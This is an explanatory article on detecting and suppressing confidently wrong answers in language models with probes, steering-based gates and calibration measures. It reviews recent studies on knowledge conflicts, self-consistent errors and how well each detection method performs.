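# Using internal conflict signals to suppress confident errors in AI models

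## What are confident errors, and what is a gate?

A confident error is a wrong answer that a language model gives with high confidence. One way to catch such errors is to look for internal conflict, which occurs when the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, carry incompatible information about that answer. This can happen even when the finished text expresses no doubt. A gate is a rule for deciding whether to intervene on an answer, based on a signal of internal conflict or some other problem. Research on gates that use internal conflict is new, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and comes from small models with openly published weights.

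Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of a fruit bowl containing blue apples and asks whether there are any blue apples. The model firmly replies that there are none. This contradicts the picture but fits what the model learned in training, where nearly every apple was red, green or yellow. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, argue that failures of this kind come from following the wrong source, not from missing knowledge. A person who sees only the reply can't easily tell that it is wrong, because the model would correctly give the same reply, just as firmly, about a bowl of red apples.

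### Inside the model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise it. Small models have a few dozen layers. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Models that accept images typically cut each image into patches and process them in much the same way.

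Attention heads do part of the revising, and every layer has several working in parallel. Each head weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one and copies information from them into the current token's vector. While the model writes about the fruit bowl, one head may bring in colour from the image patches and another the wording of the question. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the latest token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model then picks a token, appends it and repeats the process.

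"Hidden" means only that these vectors do not appear in the output. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can record them, but customers of a commercial service normally cannot. This is one reason the research relies on open-weight models.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state. The simplest kind computes p = σ(w·h + b). It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To fit the weights, researchers record hidden states from many answers and label each answer by hand or with an automatic check. In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 mathematics problems to fit probes that tell confident wrong answers from confident correct ones. They fitted a separate probe for each layer at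 each of the six tokens just after the model's answer. The two kinds of answer started to become distinguishable in the middle layers.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses the information when answering. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

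### Three measures of confidence

"High confidence" has no single meaning for a language model. Three measures are common:

- **Token probability** is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer.
- **Verbal confidence** is what the model states in words or numbers, such as "I am 90% sure".
- **Consistency** is how often the model gives the same answer when someone samples it repeatedly.

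These measures of confidence can disagree about the same answer. Suppose the model reasons in writing before it replies about the fruit bowl. In one run, it concludes that the blue objects must be plums, so it gives the token "No" a probability of 0.99. When the user asks how sure it is, it says 80%. But over ten runs its reasoning varies, and it answers "No" six times and "Yes" four times. If the threshold for high confidence is 75%, the answer counts as confident by token probability and verbal confidence, but not by consistency.

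Token probability can also understate a model's confidence in longer answers, because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. For example, "None" and "There are no blue apples" mean the same thing, but each gets only part of the probability of their shared meaning.

Researchers also combine these measures. Li and colleagues had the model express verbal confidence by filling in a field with "yes" or "no". They then used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in that field to get a graded confidence score. A result on one measure may not hold on another, so any claim about confident errors has to specify the measure used.

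### Four groups of answers

Once there is a measure and a bar, every answer falls into one of four groups.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Confident and correct: a gate should leave these alone | Confident and wrong: the confident errors, which a gate should catch |
| **Low confidence** | Doubtful and correct: useful answers that the reader may discard | Doubtful and wrong: errors that already carry a warning |

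The groups can be very uneven. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of the two small models that Li and colleagues tested, reported confidence on 97.5% of the problems in their validation set, so its two doubtful groups were almost empty and its "yes" provided almost no information.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is the nearest thing to a current count of confident errors in leading models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the original version in *AA-Omniscience*, arguing that models must recognise gaps in their knowledge, as well as get facts right, to be used reliably. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer in their own words and without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does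 not penalise refusals, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it missed. So even the most accurate model tends to give a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one. A model can also get a low rate by declining often, even if it can answer few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

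Hallucination rates have risen in some new releases and fallen in others. On the benchmark's earlier version, whose figures are not comparable with those above, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It attempted more questions and got more right (67.2% against 65.4%), but it also got more wrong, and its net score did not change. Anthropic describes the same tradeoff in Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

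These rates only roughly measure confident errors. The graders record whether the model answered but not how sure it was, so a hedged wrong answer may count the same as a confident one. The questions also test recall and come with no picture or document that could contradict what the model learned.

### The parts of a gate

A gate has three parts: a signal, a rule for deciding whether to act on it, and an action. The signal might be a probe's output, a measure of confidence or a combination. The rule is usually a threshold. The action may change the answer, lower the stated confidence, tell the user about the conflict or withhold the answer. Actions can be applied to the text or to the model's activations, for example by steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs.

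The gate that Li and colleagues built for Qwen3-4B-Instruct shows the parts at work. The model first writes its reasoning and its answer. Then come a few fixed tokens that lead up to the "yes" or "no" of the confidence field, and there the gate operates:

1. **Signal.** A probe reads the hidden state at layer 18 and returns p, its estimate that a confident answer is wrong.
2. **Rule.** If p is below 0.5, nothing happens and the model runs on exactly as it would have.
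3. **Action.** If p is 0.5 or more, the gate multiplies the output of each attention head in layers 19 to 22 by 1 + (g − 1)p, where g is a number learned in advance for that head. With g = 0.2 and p = 0.8, the head keeps 36% of its strength.

The answer stays the same, and only the stated confidence can change. The signal here indicates a likely error, and Li and colleagues did not train the probe to recognise conflicting information. A gate of this kind can work without anyone knowing why the answer is wrong.

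It helps to keep the probe and the action separate because either can fail alone. The probe may correctly identify which answers to act on, but the action may be too weak to change them. Or the action may be strong but the probe poor, so the gate reliably spoils good answers.

Temperature scaling, the older remedy for overconfidence, has no rule for choosing which answers to adjust. It divides every logit by one number, T, which the developers fit on held-out data. Suppose that for two answers, one correct and one wrong, the logit of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by 3. Both then have a confidence of 95%. With T = 2, the difference shrinks to 1.5 and both confidences drop to 82%. On a yes/no readout, scaling cannot change how the answers rank, so a wrong answer that ranked above a correct one still does. Other methods fall in between, and Li and colleagues cite one that predicts a separate temperature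 for each input. This makes the adjustment selective, but it still changes only the output score and not the computation that produces it.

### How to score a gate

Five measures recur in this research. The last three examples in the table use the same imaginary test of 1,000 questions, on which a model gives 600 confident correct answers, 200 confident errors and 200 doubtful answers. The gate withholds 150 of the confident errors and 60 of the confident correct answers.

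| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | The chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | A probe gives two errors 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.6 and 0.1. The error scores higher in 3 of the 4 pairs: 0.75 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | The average gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of answers with similar confidence | Of 100 answers at 90% confidence, 70 are right (gap 20 points); of 100 at 60%, 60 are right (gap 0). ECE is 10 points |
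| Coverage | The share of questions that the system still answers after gating | 790 of 1,000: 79% |
| Correction rate | The share of confident errors on which the gate succeeds | 150 of 200: 75% |
| Damage rate | The share of confident correct answers that the gate wrongly alters, marks as doubtful or withholds | 60 of 600: 10% |

ECE and AUROC measure different things, and a good value on one is weak evidence of a good value on the other. A model that states 70% confidence on every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. But its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because it is the same for right and wrong answers, so a gate couldn't use it to pick out the wrong ones.

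AUROC also depends on which answers are included. Over all answers, a score can do well by separating doubtful answers from confident ones, which the model's own confidence already does. The harder test is to include only confident answers and see whether the score ranks errors above correct answers. Li and colleagues come close to this test by accident, since nearly all of Qwen's answers were confident.

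AUROC also summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, while a working gate uses only one. If its designers lower the threshold, the gate fires on more answers. If the action works equally well on every answer, the correction rate and the damage rate will each rise or stay the same.

The word "correction" can also mislead, because Li and colleagues count a confident error as corrected when the model's "yes" changes to "no", even though its answer to the mathematics problem is still wrong. A gate that rewrites answers would have to produce the right answer to succeed, which is much harder. A gate that withholds answers only has to hold back the wrong one, but withholding lowers coverage. A gate that only lowers confidence leaves coverage at 100%.

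## Why does confidence alone miss these errors?

The simplest gate withholds an answer when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and it needs no access to activations. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) that language models already behave roughly this way when they can decline to answer. Such a gate can stop errors the model is unsure about, but it lets confident errors through.

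### How models decide whether to answer

Kumaran and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ran their main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o and repeated most of them on three open-weight models. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a hard test of factual recall, and gave each one four possible answers. The study had four phases:

1. The model had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice, after temperature scaling, and separately asked for its verbal confidence.
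2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. The prompt told it to do so if no answer was clearly correct.
3. The researchers raised or lowered the model's confidence by steering and checked whether it abstained more or less often.
4. They told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

To analyse the second phase, they fitted a curve that uses first-phase confidence and question difficulty to predict the chance that a model abstains. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which that chance is 50%, which was about 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek 671B and only 38% for Gemma 3 27B. The chance of abstaining changes gradually around this threshold. For GPT-4o, ten more points of confidence lowered it by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any other factor they tested,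 including difficulty and topic.

That is only a correlation, so the third phase tested for causation. It used Gemma because steering requires access to a model's activations. The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged the hidden states for each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one, which gave a vector pointing from low to high confidence. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. At full strength, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

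Steering did not give Gemma any new facts. As steering raised its confidence from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The share of all questions it answered wrongly therefore rose from about 14% to 43%.

In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction literally. At 80% confidence, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

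If confidence determines when a model abstains, a wrong answer with 95% confidence passes as easily as a correct one with the same confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Gemma's abstention depended on whether its answer was correct, apart from its confidence. After they accounted for token probability and verbal confidence, the remaining information about correctness predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, almost exactly chance.

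GPT-4o answered 36.3% of the questions wrongly when it had to answer and 13.4% when it could abstain. Some of the remaining errors were not confident, since a soft threshold also lets some doubtful answers through. A stricter threshold would block more of these doubtful errors, but it would also block more correct answers and would still miss the errors made with the highest confidence.

### A good predictor with a blind spot

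Overall, confidence is a strong predictor of whether an answer is correct. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, token probability separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o and between 0.81 and 0.89 for the other three models. Verbal confidence, which a model states along with its answer, can do even better. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA and found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for verbal confidence.

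Results on trivia may not carry over to other tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of judging authors' ages. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, so these models tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 stated nearly the same confidence every time, averaging 88 out of 100.

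Confidence can have a high overall AUROC and still completely miss one group of errors. When a test includes several kinds of error, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. Suppose confidence separates 85% of a model's errors from its correct answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97, and the other 15% no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. The overall AUROC is then 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

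Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three more samples from the same model. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other model's eight, and these are the errors that confidence misses. The numbers are tiny, but larger studies have found the same pattern.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in its main response and in 15 further samples. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The largest of these models is now well behind the best models, and the trend may not have continued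 in newer ones.

Tan and colleagues then tested four ways of detecting errors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One was semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Another was P(True), the probability that the model replies "true" when asked whether its answer is true. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two sets of questions.

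| Detection method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because these errors are defined as ones on which all the samples agree. The drop in token probability's performance is more informative, since it shows that the model's probabilities for a single answer often give no warning either. Probes also did worse on these errors but stayed well above chance.

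In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions a model could answer. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly all six times it was asked. Then they put a short text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the answers that became wrong. They chose the confidence threshold that best separated these errors from correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still had confidence above this threshold, depending on the model and the measure of confidence.

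For example, with the child's request, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave 1,338 wrong answers and 16,512 correct ones on TriviaQA. About a fifth of the wrong answers, some 270, began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.9. These confident errors are a substantial share of the errors but rare compared with correct answers. A gate that wrongly stops even a few per cent of the correct answers could therefore easily stop more correct answers than confident errors.

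Some of these "errors" may not be errors. In one of the six examples that Simhi and colleagues print, the model calls the number of different species in an area its "species richness". This is the standard term, but the dataset's answer is "biodiversity". In another, the model names Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the part in the 2018 remake, but the dataset's answer is June Lockhart, from the original series.

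Simhi and colleagues argue that the confident errors are not noise, because many of them recurred when a different text came before the question. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors. But a wrong reference answer could also make a correct response count as an error both times, so 10–40% is a rough estimate and probably too high. Meyer and colleagues corrected for mistakes in the benchmark before computing their AUROCs.

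### When sources disagree

Confidence can be especially misleading when the model has two conflicting sources and keeps choosing the same one. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate that shows how this happens. It needs only the model's text and combines three signals, each between 0 and 1:

- A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority.
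- P is the overlap between the model's answers to the original question and to a paraphrase of it.
- C is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the documents supplied with the question.

The gate computes S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3 and withholds the answer if S is above 0.55. Hintsanen tested it on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, with ten questions in each of five situations. The model was supposed to answer only in the first, where the documents contained the answer, and abstain in the rest. In the second, the documents were empty or did not contain the answer. In the third, two documents contradicted each other, and in the fourth, the documents were on the right topic but lacked the answer. The fifth combined unanswerable questions with a demand for a confident reply.

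The gate never withheld an answer in the first situation. But when the documents contradicted each other, it let through seven out of ten answers from both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The model had picked one document and stuck with it, so its samples agreed and the paraphrase made little difference. Its words also appeared in the documents, because one of them did give that answer. In the answers that passed, A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even an answer with all three at these minimums gets S = 1 − 1.39/3 = 0.54, just low enough to pass.

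The formula doesn't compare the documents with each other, so an answer that takes one side of a dispute looks just like an answer with good support. On a separate set of 100 questions with no documents, the same gate withheld 98–100% of the answers. C is always zero for these questions, which makes the gate much harder to pass.

A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient did better on the contradictory documents. With it, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o abstained on all ten questions, although each also refused one of the ten answerable questions. So these models could respond to contradictions that the gate's three signals had mostly failed to detect. Hintsanen proposes adding a signal that checks the documents for contradictions directly.

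The test was small, and its models are old. It also counted any answer to a question with contradictory documents as a hallucination, even if the model chose the correct document.

A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, took 3,000 questions that came with supporting passages and had another model rewrite the passages to include plausible falsehoods. They then sampled 15 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, under three conditions: no passage, the correct passage and the false one. The most informative questions were those that a model mostly got right with no passage and mostly got wrong with the false one, because they show the false passage overriding a correct answer the model had learned.

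Zhou and colleagues found that models became more certain, not less, when a passage contradicted what they had learned. They measured uncertainty for each token as K/Σ(aₖ + 1), where the aₖ are the K highest logits, so higher logits mean less uncertainty. When the models were given the false passage, the distribution of uncertainty became narrower in all three and also shifted lower, most clearly for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

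In the paper's opening example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who the president of the United States was. With no passage in the prompt, the top-scoring token was "Joe", with a logit of 30.6. When the prompt included a claim that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the first token of that name got a logit of 45.3. The top token's lead over the next one also grew from about 5 to about 13, so its probability was higher.

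Zhou and colleagues computed these distributions from the most confident tokens in each answer, so the model may have been less confident in other tokens. It is also debatable whether a model is at fault for trusting a passage a user gave it. But a system that retrieves documents and relies on confidence to catch bad answers would miss them in these cases.

### Can training fix it?

If a model's confidence doesn't track its accuracy, developers can try to fix this with training. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open-weight models. Each model saw a multiple-choice question and, before answering, had to predict its own accuracy, meaning the probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers trained a probe on the model's last layer to make this prediction, together with a small set of extra weights in the model.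 They tested the models on topics left out of training.

This seemed to work very well. Before training, the models' verbal confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the gain may come from using a probe instead of verbal confidence.

Yax and colleagues then tested what the models had learned to predict by comparing the predictions with both accuracy and consistency. They computed consistency from the probabilities of the options instead of from repeated samples, using the formula 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

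Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The model's accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is not. Its consistency is 0.88 in both cases, because the formula for consistency does not depend on which option is correct.

When the test questions were unlike the training questions, the predictions mostly followed consistency. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on different areas of medicine, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing, though its actual accuracy was often lower.

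In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the same model's predictions had a 0.99 correlation with accuracy. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions tracked consistency again. Over all 38,581 test questions, the predictions tracked consistency more closely as the questions became less similar to the training data.

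This kind of training therefore improves confidence scores on average but leaves many confident errors undetected. Away from the training data, a firm wrong answer gets about the same score as a firm correct one, so no threshold can separate them. The model can learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong only close to that data, so developers would need labelled examples close to whatever users might ask.

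Yax and colleagues suggest that because models learn from text that contains falsehoods, a model may be as confident in a false claim as in a true one, with nothing inside it to distinguish the two. Results from Zhou and colleagues fit this explanation. Average token probability predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA, but only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

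The explanation can't cover every confident error. Tan and colleagues trained probes that could still pick out self-consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, and 0.69 to 0.79 on a dataset not used in training. Those probes read the hidden state after the model had written its answer, while Yax and colleagues asked for a prediction beforehand, which may explain some of the difference. Both comparisons used only small models.

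Tan and colleagues improved their results from a range of 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 by adding a probe on a second model that read the first model's answer. Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

It also matters whether the model has learned the right answer. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by both this and the model's certainty. If a model has learned a falsehood and nothing that contradicts it, there may be no internal conflict to find. The errors that Simhi and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues collected are more promising, because the same model gave the right answer without the misleading text. The right answer may then still leave traces in the activations while the model writes the wrong one.

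## What is internal conflict, and how is it measured?

A gate that responds to internal conflict must measure it, but researchers disagree on what to measure. Some look for contradictions between sources of information, such as a photograph and its caption. Others look for two candidate answers active inside the model at the same time. Contradictory sources and competing answers often occur together, but either can occur alone.

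### Contradictions between sources

Tang and colleagues study models that read both images and text. They divide the information available to such a model into three sources: the image, the text of the prompt, and parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights. They treat each source as a set of simple factual statements. Two sources conflict if a statement from one cannot be true together with a statement from the other. This gives three pairings:

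- **Image against parametric knowledge:** the picture shows blue apples, but the model has learned that apples are other colours.
- **Image against text:** the prompt describes a fire, but the picture shows a calm street.
- **Parametric knowledge against text:** the prompt asserts that a heart attack is the same thing as a cardiac arrest, but the model has learned that they differ.

The scheme has no place for contradictions within one source, such as the disagreeing documents that got past Hintsanen's gate.

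An objective conflict is a contradiction within the input, or between the input and the model's parametric knowledge, regardless of how the model handles it. It becomes an effective conflict when it is active at a particular step of the model's reasoning. Suppose a user shows the model the bowl of blue apples and asks how many bananas it contains. The objective conflict over the apples' colour still exists, but it may never become effective because it is irrelevant to the question. If the user asks about blue apples instead, the conflict may become effective when the model's reasoning reaches their colour.

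The distinction matters for a gate because objective conflict depends only on the question. If the model answers the same question ten times and gets six right, the objective conflict is the same all ten times. Only a signal that varies with the model's reasoning could separate the six correct answers from the four wrong ones.

Earlier probes mostly detected objective conflict. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B questions with a passage that either agreed with its parametric knowledge or contradicted it. They fitted a probe at each layer to distinguish the two cases using the hidden state just before the answer began. The probe's accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8, and peaked at about 90% at layer 14 of 32. Another probe, which predicted whether the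 model would follow the passage or its parametric knowledge, kept improving until layer 16. This suggests that information about the contradiction appears slightly before the model selects a source.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied contradictions within the prompt, using 5,781 examples of six kinds, including planted misinformation, claims that were true at different times and documents about different people with the same name. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B could tell most kinds from consistent versions of the same input, with AUROCs above 0.85 in the middle and late layers. Conflicts over time and names became detectable earliest in the network. Misinformation and faulty reasoning, which are harder to spot from the wording, became detectable in later layers. The pattern was similar in GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from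 another developer.

Both studies took their labels from the input, so a probe could succeed by detecting an odd passage. This is a particular risk with the dataset behind Zhao and colleagues' main results, where the contradictions come from swapping one name for another in a real passage. Yang and colleagues criticise this method for producing shallow contradictions, and most of their own examples use unaltered text.

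A model can handle a contradiction badly even when a probe detects it well. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered only 19.5% of the questions about conflicts over time, one of the kinds of conflict that the probes detected earliest.

### Building a detector for effective conflict

Tang and colleagues wanted a detector that could follow a conflict token by token while the model reasons. They built it in five steps:

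1. **Collect questions with a known conflict.** For image against parametric knowledge, they used 750 AI-generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a boat sailing across desert sand. For image against text, they took about 1,000 photographs and had commercial models write misleading descriptions of them. For parametric knowledge against text, they took questions from TruthfulQA and listed wrong answers in the prompt as possible explanations.
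2. **Record the reasoning.** Three open-weight models with 7 to 11 billion parameters answered the questions, which produced 7,522 reasoning traces. The average trace was between 520 and 868 tokens long, depending on the model.
3. **Label the text.** GPT-5 picked out about 155,000 spans, which are short stretches of text that each make one checkable claim. It labelled each span as supported or as showing one of the three kinds of conflict. Every token in a span received the span's label, and tokens outside the spans counted as free of conflict.
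4. **Train a probe.** The probe reads one token's hidden state at one layer. It computes four weighted sums, one for each kind of conflict and one for "no conflict", and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The hidden states of the two smaller models contain 3,584 numbers, so the probe needs only 4 × 3,584 weights and 4 constants.
5. **Give extra weight to rare tokens.** Only about 4% to 7% of tokens were in conflict spans, so a probe that always answered "no conflict" would be right more than 90% of the time. To prevent this, the training procedure penalised a mistake on a conflict token about 8 to 12 times as heavily as a mistake on an ordinary one.

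According to GPT-5's labels, the objective conflict became effective at least once in 78% to 90% of the traces, depending on the model. The rate was lowest for pictures that contradicted parametric knowledge. R1-Onevision-7B, one of the two smaller models, showed no effective conflict in about 40% of these traces. The questions were designed to provoke conflict, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

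Three graduate-level annotators checked about a tenth of the spans. Their agreement on the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most often about whether an error came from parametric knowledge or from the misleading text, when both could have contributed.

Human checking cannot fix a more basic problem with the labels. Effective conflict is supposed to be a state inside the model, but GPT-5 never saw the model's activations. It judged the finished text against the image, the prompt and a reference answer. Its instructions were to label a span as a conflict between the image and parametric knowledge only if the span contradicted the image because of learned assumptions, and as a conflict between parametric knowledge and text if the span accepted a false assumption in the prompt.

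Both labels therefore require a false claim. If the model's hidden states carry both "red" and "blue" and the model correctly writes that the apples are blue, GPT-5 would mark the span as supported, and the probe would learn to treat its tokens as free of conflict. If the model writes "red" with no trace of "blue" in its hidden states, the span still counts as a conflict. For these two pairings, the probe may have learned to recognise errors with a certain cause rather than the competition that is supposed to precede them. The label for image against text is broader because it covers any span that reflects a mismatch between the two, which could include a correct remark that the description is wrong.

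Some evidence suggests that signals of error and signals of conflict differ. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for probes designed to detect hallucinations in Falcon-7B, an older open-weight model. When these probes read the model's output logits, they detected contradictions between a passage and the model's parametric knowledge with an AUROC of 0.517, close to chance. Probes often transfer poorly between datasets, so this doesn't show that the two signals are unrelated, but a probe that works for one may not work for the other.

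### Where the signal appears

Tang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer to see where the conflict labels were easiest to predict. In the two 7-billion-parameter models, which have 28 layers, performance rose through the early layers, peaked between layers 15 and 22, and then declined. They chose layer 20 for their main tests. In Llama-3.2V-11B, which has 40 layers, the signal stayed strong much deeper into the model, and they chose layer 39. Around these depths, attention-head activity also differed most between conflict tokens and other tokens.

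The paper describes both locations as mid-to-late layers and puts layer 39 at 78% of the model's depth. But 39 out of 40 is 98%, so the best layer in this model is practically the last. A gate that reads it has almost nothing left to adjust before the model produces its next token, and would mostly have to act on the output or on later tokens. A gate that reads layer 20 of 28 in the other model can still adjust several layers.

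A simple probe that computes a weighted sum was enough to extract the signal. A larger probe with three hidden layers, which can pick up more complicated patterns, did about as well overall. The simple probe adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run the model, so it could check every token.

### Why the headline result overstates live performance

Effective conflict is harder to detect than the headline AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 would imply. When the probe had to classify individual tokens, it missed 46.6% of those in conflict spans and wrongly flagged 11.3% of those that were not in conflict.

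At these error rates, most of the tokens the probe flags would be false alarms when conflict is rare. If 50 of the 1,000 tokens in a trace were in conflict spans, the probe would correctly flag about 27 of them and wrongly flag about 107 of the other 950. Only about one flagged token in five would be a real conflict token.

The probe did worst on images that contradicted parametric knowledge, as in the blue apples example. It classified 67.1% of these tokens as free of conflict. When it detected a conflict, it correctly identified the type for 99.4% of tokens where text contradicted parametric knowledge, 94.8% where image and text disagreed, and 80.7% where the image contradicted parametric knowledge.

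A probe can miss some of the tokens in a claim and still detect the claim. In the span "red apples on the table", the word "the" has the same conflict label as "red" but probably carries much less information about the conflict. The headline test therefore uses only the highest probability in each span. If the probe gives the five tokens of a span conflict probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, it misses four of them at a threshold of 0.5, but the span scores 0.9 and counts as detected.

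The table shows how much this changes the results. Each cell gives the range of AUROCs across the three models for telling one label from all the others.

| Label | All tokens | Only tokens in marked spans | Highest value in each marked span |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 0.82–0.89 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Image against parametric knowledge | 0.86–0.91 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Parametric knowledge against text | 0.92–0.97 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.98–0.99 |
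| Image against text | 0.95 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |

The last column depends on information that a live system would not have. GPT-5 had read the finished trace and marked where each checkable claim began and ended. The formula for the span's score also uses the probability of the span's correct label, and a live detector would have to work out that label. The first column is closer to live use, and its results are still well above chance.

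A live system could instead take the highest value over each sentence, but false alarms would add up. If the probe wrongly flags 11.3% of ordinary tokens and these mistakes are independent, a 20-token sentence without any conflict has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm. Real mistakes probably cluster, which would lower this figure. A higher threshold would lower it further but would also miss more conflicts.

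Tang and colleagues also tested whether the most frequent kind of flag among a trace's tokens revealed which kind of objective conflict the question contained. In two of the models, this method correctly identified every trace in which text contradicted parametric knowledge. It was less reliable when images were involved. In R1-Onevision-7B, for example, it misclassified 25.1% of the conflicts between image and text as conflicts between image and parametric knowledge.

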